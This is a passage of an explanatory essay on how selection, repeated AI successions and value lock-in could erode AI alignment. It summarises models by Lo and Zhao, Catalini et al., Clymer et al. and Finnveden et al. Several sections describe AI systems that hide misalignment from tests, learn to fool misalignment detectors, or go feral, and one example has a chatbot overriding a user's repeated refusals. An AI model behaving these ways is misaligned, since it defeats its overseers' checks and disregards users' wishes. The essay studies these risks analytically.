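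With perfect targeting there is no leakage. If the lineage can't restore itself at all, the favoured share is 0.05/0.10, or 0.50. If its capacity to restore itself is 0.3 of human capacity, the share falls to about 0.22. Above about 0.53 the share is zero, so in this example the incentive to help people disappears while AI is only about half as good as people at restoring itself.

Human mistakes also reduce how much alignment selection favours. For a lineage that can't restore itself, reducing targeting accuracy from 100% to 90% lowers the favoured share from 0.50 to about 0.38. Below about 74% accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all.

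Rewards in normal times can work much better than rescue after a shock. If people give extra resources to instances that help them, and the extra makes up for what those instances lose by helping, selection favours full alignment. In the example, a bonus worth 10% of an instance's normal growth would be enough. A company that sells useful AI and spends the revenue on running more of it already does something similar. The model therefore gives little reason to expect alignment to fade while customers can tell what helps them and have money to spend. Both conditions would be less likely to hold if Kulveit and colleagues are right about wages and dependence on AI.

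### How the incentive could disappear

A lineage can protect itself by building its own repair systems instead of helping people. If human restoration capacity is set to 1, each unit of growth that a lineage in the example gives up to help people yields ten units of protection after a shock. Helping people is the better choice until self-repair yields more than that. The favoured aligned share then drops straight to zero, and people no longer benefit from the growth the lineage still gives up for protection.

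Growth alone can have the same effect. If people can restore only so many instances after a shock, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows, so *A*/*H* rises without any new technology. Lo and Zhao find that this removes alignment permanently if AI can keep growing without human help. If it can't, shocks keep cutting the AI population back, and alignment may return.

People might also stop checking which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Lo and Zhao model careful checking as an inherited trait that can die out over human generations. This is odd, since governments could use taxes to pay regulators and auditors to do the checking. The temptation to free-ride is still real, though, because companies and countries face it as well as individuals.

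Good AI performance could weaken human control further. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao model people who can either keep skills that work without AI or rely on AI entirely. As AI failures become rarer, people gain less from keeping those skills and become less able to restrain AI. Lo and Zhao compare this with gradual disempowerment, since nobody decides to give up control.

### Why some alignment can be too little

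Selection settles on the aligned share that makes AI lineages grow fastest, which may be less than people need. In the model, aligned activity raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects become stronger as AI instances outnumber people. If these effects can grow without limit, people need an aligned share of at least *harm*/(*harm* + *benefit*), where *harm* is the damage from a unit of self-directed activity and *benefit* is the gain from a unit of aligned activity. When the benefit is twice the harm, the minimum is one third.

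In the example, a lineage that can't restore itself has an aligned share of 0.50, which is above one third. At a ratio *A*/*H* of 0.3, the favoured share is 0.22, so more than a fifth of AI activity still goes into helping people, but this isn't enough. The same is true at any ratio between about 0.18 and 0.53. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, human numbers eventually fall towards zero. This result bears most directly on a slow loss of control, because people could point to real benefits from AI throughout the decline.

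An AI population that can't restore itself at all is less dangerous. As human numbers fall, each shock damages the AI population more, so it shrinks and harms people less. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions AI can't drive the human population to zero, even if it is too poorly aligned to let people flourish.

Luck can also decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, people's capacity to restore AI rises with the size of the human population. More people can provide more help after a shock, which favours alignment, which in turn lets the population grow. The loop can also run in reverse, with a population decline weakening alignment and leading to further decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random shocks. In 52% of them, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations, or about 250 to 300 years, and human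 numbers kept growing afterwards.

People won one run that had five shocks in the first human generation and lost another that had only one. Early AI failures gave people time to build up their numbers before AI had much influence over them. This is a clear case of path-dependence. The 52% figure comes from chosen settings, including a shock probability of 0.10 and a cost of alignment of 0.20, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

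### After human control ends

For now, companies and governments decide which AI systems to fund and deploy, and they can hold back the ones that serve people badly. This can give aligned systems an advantage, although very harsh penalties combined with imperfect checks may favour systems that evade detection. If people lose this control, the share of AI systems that are aligned moves towards whatever level people's remaining help and rewards can support, and starting with a high share only delays the change.

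Alignment erodes fastest when people help all AI systems alike, because helping people then slows a lineage's growth and brings it no benefit. Lo and Zhao give an example with rare shocks and 50 AI generations per human generation, in which helping people lowers a fully aligned lineage's growth factor by 5% in each AI generation. The ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed instances is therefore multiplied by 0.95^50 ≈ 0.077 in each human generation. If 99% of instances were aligned at the start and the rest were self-directed, 88% would be aligned after one human generation, 37% after two and 4% after three, which is about 75 to 90 years.

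If people's help partly favours aligned systems, the aligned share falls more slowly and doesn't reach zero. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, in which the share would eventually settle at 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. At 50 AI generations per human generation, the average aligned share was at least 0.87 in every case during the first human generation after control ended. The median time to get within 0.05 of the final level ranged from 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,350 years. The change takes this long because the competing lineages grow at nearly the same rate.

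In the case where the aligned share was heading for 0.20, people needed it to be one third. The share was almost 90% in the first few decades, so anyone judging by that period would have had little reason to worry. Early good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about where such a system will settle.

The simulated adjustments took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, so their length in years depends on how long a generation lasts. If each generation lasted one week, the adjustments would take about 12 to 42 years. This conversion is rough, because a shorter generation would also be less likely to contain a shock. Still, in the model, the process would last centuries only if AI generations stay close to their present length, and Hendrycks expects them to become far shorter.

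### How far to trust the model

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts. They didn't estimate the parameters from data, and there is no record of suitable AI failures for estimating the shock probability. They tried 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself. Only 2.4% of the combinations led selection to favour enough alignment for people.

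That figure looks bleak, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. It rose to 99.7% when Lo and Zhao assumed more frequent shocks, better targeting, a smaller penalty for alignment and a lower requirement all at once. It rose to 36.4% when they kept the original ranges and added a reward equal to 20% of normal growth. Selection favoured no alignment at all in about 92% of the original combinations, even when AI could not restore itself. That share rose to 95% when AI could restore itself at a tenth of human capacity.

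The stable mixture of helpful and self-directed instances also depends on each instance acting independently, but copies of the same AI model may well all do the same thing. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example with *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10, it favours full alignment when *A*/*H* is below about 0.16 and no alignment above that. A lineage with *A*/*H* = 0.3 would have no aligned instances, whereas its aligned share would be 0.22 if instances acted independently.

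Lo and Zhao model people more crudely. They assume that AI activity raises or lowers human population growth by some amount, without modelling wages, food or land. They also measure human success only by population size. A growing and comfortable population with no say in anything would count as coexistence, so the model can't represent the milder futures that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

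Firms and governments choose which AI systems to train, buy and shut down, and they can see where a trend is leading and change their minds. This is perhaps the largest difference between the present and the model, in which AI systems compete by themselves.

### Domestication and going feral

The main reply to Hendrycks rests on human choice. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Farm animal breeding also meets those conditions, and breeders who wanted docile animals got them. AI companies can likewise select for obedience, since they have some idea of what a change to their systems will do. They also borrow ideas from one another and make large redesigns. Natural selection works best on separate lines of descent that change in small steps, so it has less influence on AI.

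Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry find the comparison of AI with livestock too reassuring. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which didn't affect whether people could control them. AI developers select for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what lets people control animals. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program only plays chess, while companies are building AI agents to act on their own across many kinds of work.

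They also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to copy and modify, hobbyists, online platforms and criminals can all keep the versions they like best. Müller and his co-authors think this is more like natural selection in an ecosystem than breeding on a farm. Boudry compares it to medieval crop and dog breeding, which had no central plan either, and expects people's varied tastes to lead AI to develop in different directions. He accepts that some of the results could be harmful, as cigarettes are, but attributes such harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

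The distinction between products that people chose and systems that nobody chose matters a great deal for a sudden takeover. It matters less for a slow loss of control, because a society could drift just as far through either.

Lo and Zhao's model can represent both pictures. Attentive breeders correspond to accurate targeting and generous rewards, which favour full alignment. AI systems that fund, copy and restore themselves correspond to a high *A*/*H*, which eliminates full alignment. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people will remain the breeders. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AI reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Boudry thinks some AI systems probably will "go feral" at some point, and that attempts to eradicate them would favour the strains hardest to remove. But he expects a long contest, like the one between computer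 viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt down the others.

People could try to keep their position by changing what competition rewards. Bostrom suggested taxing the kinds of agent that threaten to crowd out worthwhile lives and subsidising the kinds that live such lives. He thought a country that did this alone would fall behind less scrupulous rivals, so only a worldwide power with no competitors could control evolution. But such a power might also make its own mistakes permanent.

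An AI system that plans ahead might resist the pressure on its own. It could care about people, grow as fast as its rivals for now, and spend its resources on people later. No lineage in the model can do this, because each instance helps people with a fixed probability. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection and adapt to it. But people would receive little while the system waited, and it would have a reason to keep waiting as long as it had rivals. Its concern for people would also have to survive every succession.

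## The view that small errors in values accumulate from one AI generation to the next

An AI system that cares about people may pass that concern on to its successor imperfectly, even if it has no rivals. Engineers could align the first very capable AI systems and still lose alignment later, because each succession is another chance for error.

Mistakes could arise in three ways. AI systems that train or check their successors may pass on their own faults. A system's goals may shift as it learns. AI may also change what people want, and with it the standard they use to judge AI systems. None of this requires deception, and people may be pleased with the results throughout.

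### Faults that pass from one AI system to the next

The invented city's newest adviser learns partly from budgets that the last one wrote. If the last adviser undervalued flood walls, its budgets gave them too little money, and nothing in those budgets marks this as a mistake. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares AI systems that train on one another's output to "a photocopier of a photocopier".

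Their wider argument is about the cost of checking. More computing power makes it cheaper to have AI do a piece of work, but checking the work still takes an expert's time, so more and more of it goes unchecked. They express the effect on alignment as an equation, which looks like this with simplified symbols:

d*τ*/d*t* = Φ(*T*) + *τ*₀(*A* + *K*) − *η*Δ*m*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *τ* | Alignment, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect); d*τ*/d*t* is how fast it changes |
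| Φ(*T*) | Alignment gained from deliberate safety work, which takes *T* hours of expert human time |
| *τ*₀(*A* + *K*) | Alignment that AI systems inherit by training on human knowledge |
| *A* | Public knowledge, such as scientific papers |
| *K* | Firms' private knowledge, including experts' corrections of AI output |
| Δ*m* | The *measurability gap*, meaning how far the work AI can do exceeds the work people can afford to check |
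| *η* | How quickly AI systems depart from what people want inside that gap |

Suppose safety work and human data together add 0.03 to alignment each year, and *η* is 0.1. A gap of 0.2 takes away 0.02 a year, so alignment improves. A gap of 0.5 takes away 0.05, so alignment falls by 0.02 a year and would go from perfect to zero in 50 years.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen while the forces that offset it weaken. Safety work competes for the same experts as work on making AI more capable. Automating junior jobs removes the practice that turns beginners into experts. Experts who correct an AI system improve its alignment but also supply the data that will let it replace them. As AI output makes up more of the training data, less of the alignment in human data reaches new models.

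A firm that can't afford enough human checkers will be tempted to use AI ones, which get cheaper as computing power grows and appear to close the gap. But a checker with the same design and training data as the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues therefore multiply *η* by a *correlation penalty*, which they take to be much greater than 1. Suppose the penalty is 3, and AI checkers shrink the gap from 0.5 to 0.2. The loss is then 0.1 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.06 a year, so alignment falls by 0.03 a year instead of 0.02, even though the firm is checking more of its work.

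With a penalty of 3, AI checking helps only if it shrinks the gap to less than a third of its former size. The prediction of faster drift therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which Catalini and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Checkers from another company, trained on different data, might make different mistakes. If that brought the penalty close to 1, AI checking would slow the drift.

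The equation also leaves out how far alignment has already fallen, so a huge failure prompts no more repair than a tiny one. People usually try harder to fix a problem once it hurts them. Catalini and colleagues expect hidden faults to surface in sudden shocks, like the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms helped drive buyers and sellers out of the US stock market within minutes. Such a shock would do damage but also alert people to the problem.

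### Goals that shift as a system learns

A computer can preserve the text of a goal perfectly and still pursue something else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that digital error correction protects stored data and makes programs run as written, but doesn't prevent changes caused by a program correctly processing what it reads. An AI system working in the world has to keep learning facts and finding better ways to handle new problems. If its goals are stored in a separate part of the system, this learning might not change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If AI values are too, learning to do a job better could also change what a system thinks the job is for.

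*Value drift threat models* imagines an AI system with a thousand drives, one of which happens to match human interests exactly. The essay warns against relying on this apparent partial success, because training shaped the drives to raise a score together, and the matching drive has to fit in with the rest.

Goals also depend on concepts, and concepts can change. Suppose the city tells its adviser to look after "residents", which at first means the people who sleep there. Decades later, some of them live abroad and vote through AI delegates, while AI-run firms pay most of the taxes and appear on the city's register. If the adviser updates its idea of a resident to match the register, it will serve a different group even though nobody has changed its instructions. Finnveden and his co-authors think this kind of shift is especially hard to handle, and relate it to what de Blanc called an *ontological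 crisis*, in which a system's picture of the world changes so much that it is no longer clear what its old goal refers to.

Some changes are improvements, of course. An adviser that learns that lead pipes are poisoning children should spend more on pipes. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests three signs that a system has drifted instead of responding sensibly to new information:

- Its wishes contradict the original values in a way that any sensible reader would recognise.
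- An earlier version of the system, given a short and accurate summary of those wishes, is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
- Its conclusions depend on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

Having an earlier version of an AI adviser judge the current one detects slow drift much better if the earlier version is very old. Each adviser might approve of the small revisions in its immediate successor, even though the first adviser would reject the hundredth outright. This requires somebody to have kept the first adviser and to be willing to listen to it.

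Finnveden and his co-authors don't predict that goals will shift in this way. They think it might be exceptionally rare, and that an institution determined to prevent it probably could. They also doubt that AI systems' values must change for the same reasons human values do. People's values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because this flexibility helped their ancestors survive. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could remove some of these causes.

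### When people's wishes move too

Suppose AI systems always do what people want and keep updating their understanding of what that is, but also write the news, teach children and give advice. The systems would then influence the same wishes they follow, and nothing would keep either those wishes or the systems' behavior from drifting. A majority could support every change at the time, and the result could still horrify the people who were alive at the start.

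*AI models inherently alter "human values"* argues that any person or machine that restates human values changes them. Sermons and school textbooks have always done this. But a single AI model, according to the essay, can draw on the authority of science and public institutions and influence an unprecedented number of people. A model that teaches in ten thousand classrooms makes the same mistake in all of them, so its mistakes don't partly cancel the way those of ten thousand different teachers do.

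*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes how something similar could begin with one person and a chatbot. Yao distinguishes the literal content of a message from what the chatbot infers about its writer. Early in a conversation, the literal content tightly limits the reply. As the conversation grows, the chatbot builds new inferences on its earlier ones, and the message itself has less influence on the reply. The user may enjoy this, because the chatbot seems to understand them increasingly well.

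In Yao's example, an exhausted employee has until the next morning to write a report explaining a serious mistake. The employee repeatedly refuses, but the chatbot treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to do the report and keeps pressing until the employee gives in. They finish in half an hour, and the employee feels a little proud and trusts the chatbot more.

It isn't obvious that the chatbot did wrong, since it failed to do what the employee wanted at midnight but succeeded judging by how the employee felt half an hour later. Kulveit and colleagues face the same problem in judging whether a whole culture has drifted. Yao offers a conceptual framework without experiments, and being talked into finishing a report is very different from a change in what a society values. But Yao cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which even a perfectly rational user can gradually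 come to believe something false, so being careful may not be enough protection.

### A hundred successions

A simple calculation shows when small errors matter. Suppose the first adviser gives exactly the right weight to something people care about, such as the city's flood walls, and each succession then shifts that weight by 1% of its original value. The table shows how far later advisers end up from the first.

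| What happens at each succession | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% error, always in the same direction | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| A 1% error in a random direction (typical distance) | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| A 1% error in the same direction, while people correct a fifth of the existing gap | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |
| The same, but people's own wishes also move a twentieth of the way towards the adviser's | 5% | 13% | 23% |

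With a constant bias, the hundredth adviser gives flood walls no weight. With random errors, the typical gap grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 steps it is √100 × 1%, or 10%. With correction, the gap stops growing at 5%, because the fifth that the correction removes then equals the new 1% error.

The size of each error matters less than whether the errors share a direction and whether anyone corrects them. Random errors of 5% would typically leave the hundredth adviser 50% off, while a constant bias of 1% would leave it 100% off. If people fixed just a twentieth of the gap each time, the total error from the 1% bias would level off at 20%.

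The last row of the table is the worrying one. The adviser is never more than 4% away from what people currently want, so a review would find a smaller gap than in the row above. But the adviser and the people move away from the starting point together, by another 0.2% at every succession, and the calculation includes nothing that would stop this drift.

Random errors can also do harm. People have many values, and if a hundred of them drifted independently, the worst affected would probably be more than 25% off after 100 successions. That could be serious if a good future depends on all of them. At the present pace, 100 successions would take 25 to 100 years.

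### Corrections that stop working

The calculation also assumes that people can keep correcting the same fraction of the gap forever. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a reason to doubt this in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* Their *Alignment Drift Hypothesis* is that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications if developers rely on a fixed set of imperfect tests, even if they select for alignment along the way. Developers repair only the faults that the tests catch, so after many rounds, most of the remaining faults may be ones that the tests can't detect.

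Clymer and colleagues compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room. Random movement spreads the heat through the room because there are far more ways for it to be spread out than concentrated in the pot. Similarly, there may be far more ways for an AI to be misaligned than aligned, so random changes would tend to make it less aligned.

They then raise a good objection to their own analogy. Misalignment that no test detects is a special arrangement too, so it isn't clear why systems would drift towards it. The hypothesis requires there to be far more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. It also requires that training could take a system from aligned to secretly misaligned without noticeably worsening its performance. They knew of no tests of either claim.

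They also simulated a population of 10,000 AI agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Developers removed any misaligned agent they could detect and replaced it with an aligned one, whose traits came from the current population. This weeded out the agents that drifted quickly, so alignment declined more slowly over time. It fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. But when few of the original agents were slow to drift, a lot of hidden misalignment built up before the decline slowed. Depending on the starting population, drift could be too slow to matter or fast enough to be dangerous.

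In another of their simulations, developers trained a system against a detector of misalignment. Each correction improved the system's alignment but also taught it to make the detector slightly less reliable. Clymer and colleagues note that distorting whatever the detector reads could also make real systems worse at their work. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents, and that it is too early to tell for more powerful ones. Developers can also keep inventing new tests. The outcome then depends on whether the tests improve faster than the faults become harder to detect.

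### Ordinary drift between human generations

Human values have always changed without anyone directing the change. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that large states and strict social ranks would follow. Much of modern life would have shocked people in 1700, and most people now are glad their ancestors couldn't prevent it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes how the economist Robin Hanson tries to recast fears of AI catastrophe as part of a broader fear of changing values and of the future. If Hanson is right, people who worry about AI drift need to explain why it would be worse than the drift that would happen without AI.

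One difference between human and AI generations is speed. A hundred human generations take roughly 2,500 to 3,000 years, whereas a hundred AI generations could fit into one long human life. This comparison exaggerates the danger if values change less with each AI generation than with each human one. But the faster pace also means that people might have only a few decades to notice a trend, argue about it and build institutions to deal with it.

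Children rebel against their parents, but they inherit much the same body, with the same hunger, pain and need for company, which limits how far human values can drift. They also have to live in the society they create. AI successors may have neither limit, and a few companies choose what they are like, with growing help from the AI systems already in use.

That degree of control could also make AI drift easier to prevent. Parents can't inspect a child's thoughts or test a thousand copies of the child in simulated emergencies. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that people who want their values to last might prefer to hand power once to an AI system that mostly shares those values, rather than rely on an endless series of imperfect transfers from parents to children. It is less certain that developers would use this control well. An owner has much less reason to fix an AI adviser that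 drifts by 1% than one that suddenly starts wasting money, because most of the harm from the drift will fall on other people later.

Preventing all change in values would be a mistake if some of it is moral progress. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing decisions to AI systems that revise their values through careful philosophical reasoning. It argues that systems which locked in something close to present human values would probably miss almost all the value the future could contain. But people would need to tell a system that had reasoned its way to better values from one whose values had merely drifted, and both could give reasons for their views.

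## The view that early mistakes could be made permanent

The opposite worry to drift is that AI could make a society's values too stable, and an error made within a few years could last as long as the society does. Suppose the invented city eliminated drift in its budget adviser, so that every successor weighed flood walls, apprenticeships and the archive exactly as the first one did. If the first adviser weighed these slightly wrong, the city would live with the mistake for centuries.

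Most discussion of this danger builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They argue that once AI can do any work a person can, it would be technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

### What counts as lock-in

They define a feature of the future as *locked in* at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. The chances are the ones a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction would be a lock-in event, and so would a wave of settlers leaving for space in different directions if they could never coordinate again.

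*Global value lock-in* happens when the range of values that powerful actors might come to hold shrinks to a much smaller set, and it becomes very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside that set. It need not last forever, but Finnveden et al. require that it last millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

They considered a simpler definition from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which says that lock-in makes key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. But whether a change is possible depends on who is trying to make it. Rulers might be able to reverse a policy at any time but have made sure that they will never want to. The newer definition covers this case, but it also covers a society that has reflected for centuries and is simply unlikely to change its mind.

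The philosopher William MacAskill adds in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that there is no sharp line between lock-in and other path-dependence, because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. A society could therefore lock something in gradually, without any single moment that people would notice.

### How an institution could keep one goal

An institution would begin by storing its goal as a mind, because written rules leave gaps. Readers of the Bible, for example, can't ask its writers about technologies that didn't exist when they wrote it. An AI system could spend years discussing hard cases with the founders and then answer such questions on their behalf. If engineers learn to copy human brains into computers, a copy of a founder could also answer them.

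Digital error correction would then protect the stored mind. For example, the institution could keep several copies of each bit, each with, say, an independent 1% chance of flipping, and go by the majority.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | About 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | About 1 in 3 million |

The chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of copies. Running the mind is harder than storing it, because a mistake in one operation can spoil the next. The institution could perform each operation on several machines and pass on the most common answer. A longer computation has more chances to fail, so each operation has to be more reliable. But reliability improves quickly with extra machines. For a computation of *w* operations, the number of machines per operation only has to grow in proportion to log *w*, so going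 from a million operations to a trillion roughly doubles the number of machines needed for each one.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the world and replace any it lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then wipe out the goal.

None of this stops an AI system from changing as it learns, so the institution would also use resets. When a difficult question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, which had learned nothing since the founding, and tell the copy only what it needed to know. Because the wording of a briefing can affect the conclusion, the institution would brief several copies differently and let them compare conclusions. AI systems doing routine work could return to a tested state after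 every job.

Some jobs take years of learning, and an AI researcher couldn't do its work if it were reset every evening. For these jobs, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that older copies of the AI, which have spent less time on the subject, check newer ones. The older copies would have to approve each new design and would test the researcher's loyalty in simulated emergencies. A disloyal system might misbehave only in situations the testers can't simulate, so they would also need ways to read its internal workings.

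Thinking about some question might still divide the copies, or lead them to a conclusion the founders would have hated. The institution could then refuse to consider the question, whether by banning the argument, stopping all philosophy or, in the extreme, halting technological progress. This option is why Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that the institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years.

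### What the argument takes for granted

The scheme requires somebody to have solved alignment, although in an easier form than AI companies face. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban its rivals' systems. The AI's values would only have to be close to the founders'. Finnveden and his co-authors think people could probably solve this version with enough time and effort. If nobody does, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling, rather than ordinary politics to continue. Lock-in by human choice is therefore a danger for a world where alignment research has gone fairly well.

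They also assume an institution with no serious military or economic rival. It would have to stop other people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. Loyal AI systems could do the necessary surveillance cheaply, since they would far outnumber everyone else.

They call the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid, but are less sure about aligning AI systems and keeping them aligned. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

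### Other ways to make a choice last

Forethought lists several developments that could have a similar effect. One is the power to design successors, which technology might one day give to parents as well as AI developers. A dictator who designed every citizen to be content would not need a secret police force. A free society could also do harm this way by training each new generation to share its present moral views, including the mistaken ones.

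Very long lives could keep the same people in charge, but the ability to copy minds matters more. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Ending ageing alone would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that *AGI and Lock-in* cites.

People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose never to doubt again, and in a community that prized loyalty, many others might feel pressure to do the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar danger for states, which could use AI to make promises they can't take back, such as a commitment to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would badly harm them.

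Concentrated power removes competition, which has been one of the main causes of change in history. A single ruler would also hear fewer objections. An outcome could also last without a single ruler. If star systems turn out to be far easier to defend than to conquer (*defence-dominance*), whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. The rules for the first few years of settlement would then determine who owned nearly everything.

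### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers don't need all this technology from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could therefore come well before permanent rule is technically possible.

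Longer terms alone don't make a regime permanent. If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each term, they have only a 48% chance of completing seven terms, or 1,270 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the risk halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of never falling is about 81%. The idea depends on rulers becoming more secure faster than their terms grow longer, which no past regime has managed for long.

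*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more gradual version. A society might make itself stable for a few decades, then for a few centuries, as it grew surer of its values. There would be no single moment when those values became fixed. This would fit easily into a slow loss of control, because each extension of the stable period could look like ordinary prudence.

### Going off course without drift

Suppose the city writes its charter in a dry decade and fixes spending on flood walls at 2% of the budget, which is about right at the time. An AI guardian enforces the charter perfectly. The river then becomes more dangerous, and the spending needed to hold it back rises by 1% a year. After a century the city needs to spend about 5.4% of its budget, but it still spends 2% because the guardian has not drifted from its original version.

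The charter could also have been wrong from the start. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people now abhor some moral views that were once common, and that future generations may feel the same about views that seem harmless today. AI systems that never update would preserve those defects. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which this happens within a generation, with governing systems in 2050 still serving the values of 2026 after people's values have changed.

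Founders might knowingly accept a nearly right goal so that they need to hand over control only once, but an agent tends to resist changes to its goal. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that an agent with a slightly wrong moral view will probably try to preserve it, while one with a slightly wrong way of reasoning about morality might find and fix its own mistakes.

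### Why guarding against one danger increases the other

A reset removes whatever a system has learned since the founding, whether that was a corruption or an insight. An old version that checks a new one can also reject insights along with corruptions. If the founders had kept slaves, their stored minds might well have classified abolition as drift.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model one side of this trade-off. Each person in the model has an AI assistant, which builds a picture of that person's values from the past. Meanwhile, changes in technology and society alter which values work best. People learn from these changes, but their assistants pull them back towards their former selves. If the best values change at a steady speed, people end up behind them by a constant distance:

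lag = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v* | How fast the best values change |
| *w* | How fast people learn from their circumstances |
| *α* | How strongly the assistant pulls people towards its picture of them |
| *λ* | How fast the assistant updates that picture |

If the assistant has no influence, the lag is *v*/*w*. The lag is twice that when *α* equals *λ*, and six times that when *α* is five times *λ*. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but it measures only an assistant's influence.

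The effect is larger if institutions follow public opinion, because people who change slowly then hold back the institutions too. Suppose institutions adjust to people as quickly as people learn. If the assistants have no pull, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. It changes at a third of that speed if *α* equals *λ*, and at a seventh if *α* is five times *λ*.

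In a simulated shock, people whose assistants pulled strongly on them stayed badly out of step with their new circumstances. They also kept using the assistants, because each person still agreed with their assistant. In the basic equations, though, people always catch up after a single shock, so the result is a long delay rather than permanent lock-in. With the default settings, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 32 steps when *α* is 0.1 and every 89 steps when it is 0.5.

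The model also assumes that adapting to circumstances is always an improvement. Someone who learned to inform on the neighbours in a police state would count as better adapted, and an assistant that discouraged this would count as a drag. The model can therefore show the harm of keeping values fixed but not the benefit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants exert less pull on a person who is out of step with the times. To do that, an assistant would have to know which new values deserve adopting, which is the hard part of telling drift from progress.

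Leaving values open to revision is also risky. If each generation can amend a charter, good arguments can change it, but so can manipulation, fashion and the slow joint drift of people and their advisers. Drift and lock-in can also happen together. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes AI systems that learn from people whose beliefs they have already influenced, a feedback loop in which beliefs might shift first and then become fixed. After new GPT models came out, the diversity of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly and stayed lower, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the models caused the drop.

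### Doubts about permanence

Nothing people have built so far has been nearly this stable. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review of MacAskill's book, disputes the claim that history tends to move from an early flexible period to a later rigid one. MacAskill answers elsewhere that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval. He gives the example of a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a fixed future could follow a turbulent past, but it gives no reason to think that society behaves this way.

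Karnofsky gives a more detailed reason in *Weak point in "most important century"*, though he regards lock-in as one of the least developed parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. Emperors who wanted to keep things as they were failed because they died, new generations replaced their supporters, and they couldn't watch everyone or prevent droughts. Advanced technology could remove all these obstacles. Competition between societies looks much harder to remove, since even a government with total control at home could face an attack from outside.

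Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. The first country with very advanced AI could gain a lead worth centuries of progress. The great powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements might be too hard to attack. He is far from confident in any of this. He also notes that competition could itself make the future predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings filling the galaxy. That could also count as lock-in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, although nobody would have chosen it.

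In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi writes that world government, strong coordination between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such an outcome. Each could also help a mistake last.

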